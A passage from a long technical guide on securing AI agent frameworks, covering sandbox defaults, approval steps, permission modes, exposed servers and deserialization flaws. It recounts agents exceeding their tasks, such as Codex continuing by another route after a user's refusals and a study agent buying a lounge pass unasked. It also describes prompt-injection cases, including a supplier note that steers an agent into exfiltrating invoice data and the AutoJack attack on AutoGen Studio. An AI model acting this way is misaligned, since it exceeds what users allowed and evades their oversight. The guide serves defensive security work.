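| OpenClaw, spring 2026 | Sandbox off | Turn on containers for tool calls |
| OpenShell, March 2026 | Limits on files, network and processes | Run a chosen agent inside it |
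| OpenSandbox, used through LiteLLM | No outgoing network access | Allow internet access, or write a network policy |
| Hyperlight package for Agent Framework | A new micro-VM for each call | List the folders and internet domains the code may use |
| E2B's tools for CrewAI | A new sandbox for each tool call | Keep one sandbox across calls |

The OpenShell entry comes from NVIDIA's *What is the best way to sandbox AI agent code execution* (2026), and the OpenSandbox entry comes from LiteLLM's *Swap OpenAI Code Interpreter for E2B/OpenSandbox*. Microsoft documents the Hyperlight settings, and E2B documents its own.

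This comparison favors the restricted products, because four of the six are sandboxes or add-ons for sandboxes, and anyone who installs one has already decided to isolate the code. Claude Code and OpenClaw are finished agents, and many of their users want them to work on their own files immediately. The table therefore doesn't show that agents in general are moving to safer defaults. Even the same agent can start with or without a sandbox. NVIDIA's example starts Claude inside OpenShell, with the default restrictions, in one command, while a developer who started Claude Code directly that spring would have had no sandbox.

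Using a new sandbox for every call has a narrower benefit than the others. It stops a harmful script from leaving files for the next script, but the first can still do harm while it runs. CrewAI's *Daytona Sandbox Tools* offers another way to limit scripts by providing separate tools for shell commands, Python and files, so a developer can leave out the ones an agent doesn't need.

Restricted defaults also create work for developers. If the chart script needs to download a library, it will fail in a sandbox with no network access, and the quickest fix is to allow the whole internet. The Hyperlight package lets the developer allow a single domain instead, and even a single type of request to it. But if the developer lists a domain without specifying a request type, the sandbox permits every type it supports, according to the package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Microsoft's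 sample configuration lists GitHub's programming interface this way. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so a script restricted to that domain might still be able to send the shop's sales figures to a stranger's account.

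## Deciding when a person must approve

A network rule can allow or block uploads to GitHub, but it can't distinguish a sales report that the shop wants to publish from a stolen one. For actions that are only sometimes right, a developer can add an approval step. This step protects the shop only if the framework pauses before the actions that need review and the person reviewing them can recognise a bad one.

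### How the pause works

Suppose the shop's support agent can issue refunds, and the developer wants a person to check each one. With the approval component that LangChain supplies, a refund goes like this:

1. The model writes a call to the refund tool, with an order number and an amount.
2. The framework checks the call against a policy that the developer has set.
3. If the call needs approval, the framework stops the run and saves its state so that it can continue later.
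4. The person sees the request, in whatever form the developer's program displays it.
5. The person approves the call, edits it, rejects it or writes a reply.
6. The framework runs an approved or edited call. After a rejection or a reply, it sends the person's message to the model instead.
7. The model carries on from there.

Microsoft Agent Framework ends the run when an action needs approval. According to Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, the run returns a response describing the input it needs, and the developer's program has to get the answer and pass it into a new run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* allows "a person or policy" to make the decision, so an approval in an OpenAI agent's records doesn't prove that a person looked at the action.

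A rejection covers only one call, and the model may then look for another way to do the same thing.

### Whether a new tool needs approval

| Framework | Approval for a newly added tool | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain's `create_agent` | Off | `HumanInTheLoopMiddleware`, which the developer adds |
| Deep Agents | Off | `interrupt_on`, with the tool's name |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Off | `needsApproval` on the tool, in the TypeScript version |
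| Microsoft Agent Framework | Available for chosen tools; default not established | Not established |
| CrewAI | Not established | Not established |
| Google ADK | Not established | Not established |

A developer using one of the last three can find out by adding a harmless tool and checking whether it runs without a pause.

LangChain describes `interrupt_on`, which controls approvals in Deep Agents, as a list of tool names, each marked true, false or with a custom setting. A developer who later adds a refund tool has to remember to list it there. One example in LangChain's overview gives an agent a tool named `run_query` and sets no approvals, so a developer who copies it gets an agent that queries a database without asking for approval.

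### What the request leaves out

An approval request can look harmless because it shows only the next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". An injected instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the tool, and the filename doesn't show that the file contains full invoice rows.

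Eighty volunteers each used one of four versions of the approval screen, with 20 people per version. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
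| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The gain from linking the steps could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 more. Half the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Someone who sees one harmful request in a thousand will probably miss a larger share of them.

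The wording of an approval request can also mislead, because the model often writes it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) points out that a dangerous command can come with a calm explanation. Joshi, who built a desktop agent program called Crewroom, recommends putting the program's own warning above the model's description.

### What 21 products do

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026), Wang, Li and Tian argued that agent security depends on people at least as much as on algorithms. They reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 widely used agent products and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026. For the products, they used public documentation, engineering blogs, safety reports and accounts of incidents. Two researchers separately classified a random fifth of the papers and products and agreed on a scheme. One then classified the rest, and the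 other spot-checked the work.

A study of 21 products found limits on what the agent can reach in 16 of them, runtime approval in 15 and written policies in 14. Its detailed approval table includes LangChain and Microsoft Agent Framework, but not CrewAI or Google ADK. The figure for policies may be too high, because the 14 sets of policies in the detailed policy table belong to only 11 products. Claude Code has three sets and the code editor Cursor has two.

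Some of these policies are only text that the model reads. Wang and colleagues put five of the 14 in this group, including Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md` file and Cursor's rules files. They consider such a policy "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave", because an injected instruction can contradict the file. Claude Code and Cursor also offer rules enforced by code.

The survey also sorts products by what happens before the user configures anything:

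| Default stance | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Actions go ahead until the user restricts them | Aider, a coding agent with no sandbox |
| Partial | Common actions go ahead and riskier ones need approval | Claude Code, Cursor |
| Closed | The product refuses actions until the user allows them | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Tiered | Different parts of the product have different defaults | OpenClaw, Amazon Bedrock |

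The boundaries between these categories are loose. Wang and colleagues also count Cursor's Auto-Run as open, although it is a mode that skips approvals rather than Cursor's ordinary default, which they class as partial. They class Codex as closed but note elsewhere that it automatically approves actions inside its sandbox.

Wang and colleagues call the adoption figures a "natural experiment". They think companies working independently all chose to involve people because this is more reliable than leaving the decision to a model. But a natural experiment needs outcomes to compare, such as rates of serious incidents in products with and without approval, and the survey counts only features. A company might add approval because it is cheap to build, because customers expect it, or because it passes responsibility to the user. Companies can also copy each other, so their choices may not be independent.

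The same paper calls current human participation "broken", which is hard to reconcile with treating its popularity as evidence that it works. The figures do show that many companies find approval practical. The survey's finding that no product used a model to check actions against the user's intent is out of date. Claude Code now defaults to auto mode, which uses a model to check whether the user authorised an action.

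### How people answer

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to check whether the patterns held more widely. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read approval requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through all the requests, and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

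Most people (76.6%) checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. Almost everyone was more willing to grant read-only access. 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator access.

These are volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and some are probably flattering. On another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. But software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because people may approve requests out of fatigue rather than satisfaction.

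Refusals can be unclear as well. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. They may have objected to the whole approach, but the approval screen recorded only objections to particular actions.

Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment that measured decisions directly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had flagged. A third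 group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Method | Average number of requests | Overreach blocked | Average time, including setting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every action | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model review first | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

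The rules blocked the least because people seldom used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two of the seven overreaching actions without stopping any necessary work, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

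Under model review, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions, so people had approved all of the 46% that went ahead. This shows that a reviewer that asks a person about every suspicious action is only as strict as that person. The experiment did not test what happens when the model misses an overreaching action.

Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Across the three groups, people allowed about 90% of the requests to call the airport and confirm a flight. Nobody had asked the agent to make the call, but a traveller might welcome it. More than a third of the people who had to review every action let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. That is harder to explain, although they had nothing real to lose.

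The comparison with the rules group has other weaknesses. Yan assigned some later recruits only to that group, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The gap between rules and approval for every action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the gap between rules and model review didn't. People in the rules group who had chosen "never" for a category also saw no requests for it, which partly explains the group's higher approval rate.

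### Who may widen a permission mode

A permission mode is a setting that controls which actions an agent can take without asking a person. Several people and files may be able to change the mode, and Joshi treats who or what can change it as a decision that developers must make for every agent program.

A developer might download a sample project whose settings file allows all shell commands. If the agent program combines every settings file it finds, opening the project lets the agent run those commands without the developer's approval. The project's author has made that choice for the developer. A teammate could do the same by adding one line to a shared settings file.

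Joshi describes two safer designs. The program can accept wider permissions only from the user's own settings, or it can accept them from a project after the user has said they trust its folder. A file that only forbids actions is less dangerous because it can't give the agent more power. The trust check has to cover "allow" rules and also project settings that add folders, change the default mode, alter the sandbox or set environment variables, since these can widen access too.

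A developer may click "trust" on a folder to read its code, without realising that this also activates the project's permissions. Files can also change after the folder is trusted. Joshi notes that a program may check whether a project's list of automatic commands has changed, but not whether someone has edited the scripts those commands run.

The model should not be able to expand its own permissions. Joshi recommends saving "always allow" decisions in a file that the model can't write to, and ignoring any claim in a tool call that the user has already agreed. The framework should check prohibitions first, so that an old approval can't override a newer ban.

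Most of Joshi's evidence comes from Crewroom. Joshi assessed it against a 30-item checklist and found that 11 items held and 14 failed, including the rule about prohibitions. Joshi did not test the other five. The case for separate trust doesn't depend much on those tests, because it follows from the fact that other people can write project files.

Users can also widen permissions by accident. In Strands Agents, another framework, a developer can let people answer "trust", which approves the current call and skips later approval requests for the same tool until the session ends. The example in Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* turns this on for a tool that deletes files. Someone who answers "trust" when the agent asks to delete old logs also approves every later deletion it makes with that tool in the session. The developer can list tools that always need approval, and a deletion tool should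 be on that list.

When an agent runs overnight, nobody is there to approve its actions. Joshi recommends immediately refusing any action that would need approval and telling the model that no one was present. If the job can wait, the shop could instead save the request until morning, which LangChain's component allows. Switching the agent to a mode that never asks for approval is riskier. In the programs Joshi tried that had such a mode, it also removed the sandbox, though this is from Joshi's memory and not a recorded test.

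### More requests or fewer

The case for asking the user often is that the user may be the only one who knows the answer. If a shop owner tells an agent to "clear out the old files", even a better model can't know that one folder holds the only copy of last year's accounts. Wang and colleagues add that injected text may mislead a model that reviews the agent's actions, along with the agent itself.

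The case against requiring approval is that people get used to approving. Someone who has stopped reading the requests adds no judgement, but the agent's records will still show their consent. Careful reading also takes time. People in the invoice study took 33 seconds with the linked summary, and at that rate 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes. But every request the developer removes leaves a decision to the model or a rule, and auto mode's reviewer missed about 17% of real overeager actions.

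Yan's experiment gives little evidence that cutting approval requests is enough to make people careful. People who saw 10 requests blocked no more overreach than people who saw 18. But the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to test fatigue. Someone facing hundreds of requests a week might benefit much more from having fewer.

Giving an agent less authority reduces the harm it can do and leaves fewer decisions for a person to supervise. Wang and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, because commands could run inside the sandbox without approval. But a sandbox limits harm only if it restricts the agent to what the task requires. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too.

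The shop can treat refunds the same way. The tool's code can limit each refund to the card that paid for the order and to the amount the customer paid. The person approving then doesn't have to check where the money is going, and a hijacked agent can't pay someone who never bought anything. The developer could let refunds under $50 go ahead without approval, up to a total of $500 a day, and require approval for the rest. If five of the day's 100 refunds need approval, someone has five requests to read instead of 100. A hijacked agent could still give away $500 a day in undeserved refunds without approval, so the developer should set the daily total at an amount the shop can afford to lose.

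## Deciding who can reach the running system

The shop's limits on refunds depend on customers being able to reach the agent only through the chat window. Many frameworks also have a web page where the developer edits agents, starts them and answers approval requests. A stranger who can open that page may be able to approve refunds or remove the limits.

### Why a laptop tool has a web server

A visual editor that runs in a browser needs a server behind it, even when both are on the same laptop. Frameworks also include servers so that other programs, such as the shop's website, can start an agent. While only the developer can reach the server, it can manage without a login. Four things change when the developer puts it on a network:

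| Setting | On one laptop | On a network |
|---|---|---|
| Listening address | `127.0.0.1` accepts connections only from the same machine | `0.0.0.0` accepts connections from anyone who can reach the machine |
| Login | The laptop's own password keeps strangers out | Without a login, every visitor has the developer's powers |
| Cross-site requests | A malicious website may send requests through the developer's browser | It may do so through the browser of anyone who uses the server |
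| Stored keys | Often the developer's own test keys | A visitor who can run an agent can use the company's keys without seeing them |

The address `127.0.0.1` is also called localhost or loopback. A developer might change it to `0.0.0.0` to show a colleague a demo. They might also change it because the server runs in a container, since software outside the container usually can't reach a server that listens only on localhost. The change takes a few characters, and the developer can make it without being reminded to add a login.

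Any website can make a cross-site request, in which a visitor's browser contacts another server. That server's settings determine which websites may read the replies and whether the browser includes the visitor's login.

### PraisonAI's missing login

PraisonAI is a framework for building teams of agents. OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, describes an old web server that was still in the package. The server's code switched login off and set the server to listen on `0.0.0.0`. Anyone who could reach it could list the agents and start the workflow the owner had configured. PraisonAI's sample deployment file recommended the same two settings. The flaw affected versions 2.5.6 to 4.6.33, and the advisory lists 4.6.34 as the fix.

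Visitors couldn't give the agents new instructions through this server, because it ignored the text of their messages and ran the configured workflow. The damage they could do therefore depended on what that workflow did. If each run cost 50 cents in model fees, a visitor who started it 10,000 times would cost the owner $5,000. A workflow that sent emails or changed records could do more harm.

The first fix did not cover the command that generates new servers. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026), developers who followed PraisonAI's quickstart before version 4.6.40 got a server with no login and no warning about it. The advisory's severity score is 9.8 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the earlier advisory. It describes the generated server as reachable over the network, but the code it quotes makes the server listen only on localhost by default. A generated server was probably open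 to the network only if the developer also copied the address from the sample file or chose a similar one.

### Langflow's automatic login

Langflow is a popular visual tool for building agents. Until October 2026, anyone who opened its editor was automatically signed in as a superuser, an administrator with full control. An earlier version of Langflow's page *API keys and authentication* explained that all users shared the editor "without password protection" and warned developers never to expose Langflow's ports directly to the internet.

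The automatic login default also made another flaw, CVE-2026-33017, easier to exploit. Langflow lets an owner publish a flow (an agent workflow) so that strangers can use it without logging in. Because of the flaw, this feature accepted code from those strangers and ran it on the server without a sandbox. An attacker needed a public flow, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* points out that automatic login let an outsider meet every condition for the attack. This exposed even servers whose owners had never published a flow.

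In July 2026, IBM, which publishes security notices for Langflow, treated automatic login itself as a flaw. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) describes CVE-2026-9103, which let anyone who could reach the server get a superuser token that lasted 365 days. The cross-site settings also allowed requests from any website, so a malicious site might steal a token through a developer's browser. The warning about internet ports didn't cover that danger, because the browser could be on the same laptop as Langflow.

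IBM lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected and 1.10.1 as the fixed version. But 1.10.1 still had automatic login on by default, and IBM doesn't explain in its notice what the update changed. A developer who installed it and read no further could easily have thought that Langflow now required a password.

### Four hours and 20 hours

Sysdig, a company that sells tools for detecting attacks, reported unusually fast exploitation of both PraisonAI and Langflow. Its records show three different kinds of activity:

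| What Sysdig recorded | Time after the advisory | Kind of activity |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner read PraisonAI's list of agents without logging in | 3 hours 45 minutes | Scanning |
| Someone tried to run a test command through Langflow | 20 hours | Attempted exploitation |
| Someone extracted passwords and keys from a Langflow decoy | Just under 25 hours | Compromise of a decoy |

Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, calls the PraisonAI activity rapid exploitation. The scanner confirmed that the login was missing, but it never started a workflow. Clark reasonably interprets this as validation, in which someone records vulnerable servers and may return later with other tools.

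The four-hour figure also depends on which disclosure it is measured from. Clark counts from 11 May 2026, when GitHub added the advisory to its database. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026), a copy of the official record, shows that the CVE entry was already public on 8 May, with a title describing the missing login and a link to PraisonAI's advisory. The scan came about 76 hours after that entry. The scanner's operator may have been reacting to GitHub's listing or may have been preparing for three days.

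The evidence for Langflow is stronger. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes attacks on honeypots, decoy servers that the company set up to record attacks. The attacks came from six internet addresses over 48 hours. Four addresses sent identical code, which Sysdig attributes to one likely operator. The other two both sent data to the same server, so there may have been as few as two operators.

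Sysdig wrote in its headline that attackers "compromised" Langflow systems in 20 hours, but only the first attempt came at 20 hours. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) puts the theft almost five hours later. Both happened on Sysdig's decoys, so the records don't identify a real company that lost data. They also can't rule out earlier attacks elsewhere, because Sysdig set up the decoys only after the advisory came out.

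Even with these qualifications, the attacks began long before the fix was released. Langflow released version 1.9, the first stable version with the fix, on 13 April, 27 days after the advisory. Until then, owners had to keep untrusted users from reaching the server or turn off public flows. Owners who had put Langflow behind a separate login, as the documentation recommended, were already protected when the attacks began.

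### When an agent browses from the same machine

Keeping the server on localhost blocks direct connections from other machines, but not from software on the same machine. That software includes the agent, which may browse web pages written by strangers. If a page can make the agent or its browser contact a local server, the request comes from the same machine, so the localhost restriction doesn't block it.

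Microsoft (2026) demonstrated this problem, which it named AutoJack, in AutoGen Studio, a visual interface for AutoGen. A development version had a connection point for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. The connection point accepted requests that appeared to be local, didn't check for a login and ran whatever program a request named. In the demonstration, an agent asked to summarise a malicious page opened the calculator on the developer's computer.

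Turning on AutoGen Studio's login didn't protect this connection point, which could start other programs. The login code skipped it because the connection point was supposed to make its own check, which nobody had written. A developer who turned on the login would reasonably have expected it to cover this part of the program.

Microsoft says the agent's browser passes AutoGen Studio's check on where requests come from, but doesn't clearly explain why. Browsers label these requests with the website the page came from, and AutoGen Studio accepted only labels naming the local machine. A request from an outside website's page should normally carry that website's label, even in an agent's browser. The wider warning doesn't depend on this point, because an agent's code tool can send requests without a browser and so isn't bound by the browser's labels.

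Few people had the vulnerable code, because a normal installation gave users 0.4.2.2, which didn't have the connection point. The flaw affected only people who had asked for a pre-release or built the program from GitHub. Microsoft stated that the code was never in a release on PyPI, but The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-releases from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found it in both. Microsoft fixed the code on GitHub, but when The Hacker News checked, PyPI had no fixed version for people using the pre-releases.

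In 2024, the *AutoGen Studio* page on PyPI carried a warning that the program was for prototypes and was "not meant to be a production-ready app". This clearly applied to putting the program on the internet, but not to testing a browsing agent on a laptop, which was the kind of prototyping the program was meant for. Microsoft now recommends running browsing agents under a separate user account, in a container or in a virtual machine, and requiring a login for powerful services even on localhost.

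### Paperclip's two modes

Paperclip, a server for running teams of agents, had problems both on networks and on laptops. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026) describes three critical flaws that Oasis Security found across two modes.

Paperclip's "authenticated" mode requires users to log in. But according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Paperclip Flaw Allowed Admin Access, Code Execution*, anyone could create an account without confirming an email address. Paperclip also failed to check whether a user was allowed to import a "company", a bundle of agents and the commands they run. Together, these faults let a stranger run commands on the server. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41679* confirms that the default configuration was vulnerable before version 2026.416.0.

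A login identifies an account, but the server still has to decide what that account may do. Langflow's current defaults also let anyone register, but new accounts stay inactive until an administrator activates them. Paperclip had no such step, so almost anyone could register and log in.

The flaw in local mode let a malicious website use the developer's ordinary browser, without a browsing agent, to send requests that Paperclip accepted as the administrator's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* reports that version 0.3.1 fixed this by checking the hostname, the name the browser had used to contact the server, and that version 2026.416.0 fixed both flaws in authenticated mode, partly by allowing only administrators to import new companies.

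### Passwords that everyone can read

A sample file can also turn on the login but leave the server open. The sample deployment file for Agnai, an open-source chat program that people can run on their own servers, contains a fixed administrator password. Every server set up from the unchanged file has the same password, which anyone can look up.

Langflow had a similar problem that was harder to notice. *H3-2026-0055*, an advisory from the security company Horizon3, describes an administrator account that Langflow created for automatic login, with a published username and password. Turning off automatic login should have removed the account, but the account remained if anyone had used it. In version 1.10.1 and earlier, an owner who followed the advice to require a login could still have a server that accepted the published password. In July, Langflow (2026) released version 1.11, which removed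 the old default password.

### Whether the default was at fault

| Case | Shipped default | What the documentation said | Exposure | Known exploitation | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI | No login | Sample file recommended an open address without a login | Old or generated servers on a reachable address | Scanning | 4.6.34 for the old server, 4.6.40 for generated ones |
| Langflow | Automatic login as administrator | Explained the default and warned against exposing the server | Reachable servers, and possibly laptops that visited a malicious site | Attempts on decoys, with data taken from them | 1.9 for CVE-2026-33017; login on by default from 1.13 |
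| AutoGen Studio | A connection point without a login | For prototypes only | Two pre-releases and some GitHub builds | Microsoft's demonstration | Fixed code on GitHub |
| Paperclip, authenticated mode | Open registration | Not established | Reachable servers before 2026.416.0 | Not established | 2026.416.0 |
| Paperclip, local mode | No hostname check | Not established | Developers who opened a malicious site | Not established | 0.3.1 |
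| Agnai | Fixed administrator password in a sample file | Not established | Servers set up from the unchanged file | Not established | Set a new password before starting the server |

In PraisonAI and Agnai, the insecure default was the flaw. Someone who copied PraisonAI's sample file would have followed the project's recommendation and published an agent that required no login. The password in Agnai's file is easy to change, but the developer has to notice that it needs changing.

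Paperclip's open registration, which was on by default, let strangers exploit a fault in how the server checked permissions. It would have mattered much less if those checks had worked properly. In AutoGen Studio and in Paperclip's local mode, the main problem was missing checks in the code, and developers who ran the software on their own machines were doing nothing unusual.

IBM was right to treat Langflow's default as a flaw. Langflow's maintainers have the best case for blaming operators, because anyone who put the default setup directly on the internet had ignored a clear warning in the documentation not to expose the server. But the warning didn't protect operators from the cross-site problem or the leftover account, and many people use Langflow for public demos and chatbots, so it was always likely to end up on public servers.

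Langflow began requiring a login by default in version 1.13, released on 22 October 2026. The server now won't start if login is on and the owner hasn't set a password. Existing users who upgrade without preparing may be unable to sign in to the account that owns their flows, because Langflow generated that account's password and never showed it to them. The documentation explains how to recover the account by temporarily turning automatic login back on, with access restricted to the local machine.

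Upgrading also leaves some old access in place. Langflow warns on its current authentication page that an old settings file with automatic login switched on overrides the new default. Turning automatic login off doesn't cancel sessions or keys that Langflow has already issued, and the cross-site settings still allow requests from every website. An owner whose server was once open to the internet should therefore replace its keys, including the model and database keys stored on it, and list the websites that may contact it. The owner can check whether login is required by opening the editor on another computer, in a browser that has never signed in.

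## Checking what the framework trusts in its own code

A login keeps strangers out of the editor, but the shop's customers can still write to the agent. The framework saves, reloads and sometimes searches their messages, using code that developers rarely read. A fault in that code can let a customer do things the developer never allowed any tool to do.

### How saved text becomes an object

Suppose a large refund has to wait overnight for a manager's approval. The framework keeps the conversation until then:

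1. While the agent runs, the conversation is a set of objects in memory, such as messages, tool calls and results.
2. The framework converts the objects to text or bytes and stores them. This step is serialization.
3. In the morning it reads the stored record and builds the objects again, which is deserialization. Labels in the record determine what type of object to build.
4. The agent continues from where it stopped.

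Some of the stored text came from a customer, or from a model that had read the customer's message. If that text has the same form as one of the framework's labels, and the framework didn't mark it as plain data in step 2, step 3 may build an object the customer chose. Some objects read passwords, open files or run code when they are built.

The record contains model output, which a prompt injection can influence. That output is untrusted input when the framework loads it, just as it is when a tool passes it to a shell. Developers can easily overlook this danger because the framework wrote the record itself.

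Memory stores, which hold text for the agent to search in later conversations, can have similar faults. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026) describes a flaw in Semantic Kernel, an older Microsoft framework, where the way one store filtered its contents could let an attacker run code. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it in version 1.39.4 of the Python package. In the .NET edition, a file-transfer function that the model could call would write to any local path until Microsoft fixed it in version 1.71.0.

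Some prompt files contain templates that the framework executes, and others describe objects for it to build. Even opening a prompt file can be unsafe. The Executive Brief's *Langflow, LangGraph, LangChain get exploited via basic bugs, not “AI risk”* reports that the security company Cyera found a path traversal flaw in LangChain's prompt loader, in which a file name leads the program outside the folder it should stay in.

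### LangChain's serialization flaw

In December 2025, LangChain disclosed a serialization flaw, CVE-2025-68664, in `langchain-core`, the package its other Python libraries are built on. According to GitHub's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), the functions that write records did not mark user data that resembled LangChain's own labels. The advisory rates the flaw critical, and its scoring details give a score of 9.3 out of 10.

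GitHub lists 12 affected uses, including a component that keeps message history, some caches, a document store and prompts downloaded from LangChain's public hub. The most common attack route was through extra fields in a model's response, which an attacker could influence by prompt injection, so an agent could be vulnerable even if it had no dangerous tools.

The missing mark was a programming error, but a default made it worse by letting the loader fetch secrets from the program's environment variables. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 correct the error. By default, the loader also no longer fetches those secrets, it builds only types on an approved list, and it blocks Jinja2, a template format that can run code.

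In Claroty's podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal said that an attacker could have used this flaw against any agent built on LangChain, and that it allowed remote code execution. That goes further than the advisory. For example, the flaw affected the older version of LangChain's event-streaming function but not the current one. The loader also built only types from three LangChain packages. Tal may still be right about code execution in some programs, since the old loader accepted Jinja2 templates.

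### LangGraph's saved state

*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes two flaws in LangGraph that together let an outsider run code on a server. One was an SQL injection, in which input changes the meaning of a database query. The other was unsafe loading of records saved in MessagePack, a compact storage format. A third flaw allowed a similar injection when LangGraph kept its records in Redis, another database.

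LangGraph's default configuration was not vulnerable to this attack. The attack worked only if the developer hosted the software, stored conversations in SQLite and let users supply the filter for searching past states. Porat says LangChain's managed service, which uses PostgreSQL, was not vulnerable. The table also lists two related flaws that LangChain disclosed in 2026.

| Flaw | Kind of fault | What had to be in place | Severity | Fixed in |
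|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | SQL injection | SQLite storage and a filter that users control | 7.3 | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Injection into a Redis query | Redis storage and a filter that users control | Not established | `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2026-27794 | Unsafe loading of cached results | Caching turned on, and an attacker able to write to the cache | 6.6 | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.0 |
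| CVE-2026-28277 | Unsafe loading of MessagePack records | Lasting storage, and an attacker able to write to it | 6.8 | `langgraph` 1.0.10, with strict mode on |
| CVE-2026-48775 | Unsafe loading of JSON records | Lasting storage, and an attacker able to write to it | 6.8 | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.1.1 |

The severity score for the SQLite flaw comes from The Hacker News (2026), and the scores for the other three come from OSV's *CVE-2026-27794* (2026), *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) and *CVE-2026-48775* (2026).

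Severity scores for single flaws can understate what an attacker could do by combining two. The MessagePack flaw's score is based on an attacker who already has privileged access, which they would need to change the stored records. With the SQL injection, an outsider could supply a false record without that access. A developer who installed updates in order of severity might have fixed both flaws last.

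LangChain's advisory for the MessagePack flaw, GitHub's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), reports no known exploitation and no practical way to exploit the flaw "in existing deployments today". Porat had reported both flaws to LangChain in November 2025. LangChain had fixed the injection by the time it published the advisory in March, so its statement was reasonable for anyone who had updated the SQLite package, but anyone who hadn't could still have had both flaws.

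The MessagePack fix also has to be turned on. LangGraph 1.0.10 added a strict mode that builds only approved types, but left it off by default. Without it, LangGraph still builds types it doesn't recognise and logs a warning. A scanner that compares version numbers would mark the flaw as fixed, although the default settings leave it open. LangChain probably wanted to avoid breaking saved conversations that contain a developer's own types.

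A developer can turn on strict mode with the environment variable `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK`. LangGraph then derives most of the approved list from the types the agent uses. Some storage components can't accept this list, and LangGraph may then skip the check and issue a warning, so strict mode can fail open.

NVD's *CVE-2026-27794* explains that the cache flaw came from a default fallback to pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. Caching itself was off by default, so only developers who had turned it on were vulnerable.

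Porat wrote on 11 June 2026 that JSON loading did not lead to code execution. Five days later, the CVE record for CVE-2026-48775 described a flaw through which it could. According to LangChain's account, given in GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), the risk again arises only after someone has gained access to the stored records. In under four months, LangChain had disclosed flaws in how LangGraph loads all three formats.

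### What Check Point presented at Black Hat

On 5 August 2026 Porat and Tal presented their research at the Black Hat security conference. The Register, a technology news site, counted 11 vulnerabilities across LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google ADK. Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, lists the main kinds:

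- insecure deserialization
- server-side request forgery, in which a server fetches an address that an attacker chose
- path traversal
- use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released

Programmers have known about these faults for decades. Check Point argues that they do more damage in agent frameworks, which have unusually wide access to data and other systems. Tal gives larger totals of 21 findings and 12 CVEs for the whole project, which also covered Cloudflare's platform for running code. The public accounts don't list all 11 flaws or describe the one in AutoGen.

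| Product | Fault | Vendor's response | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
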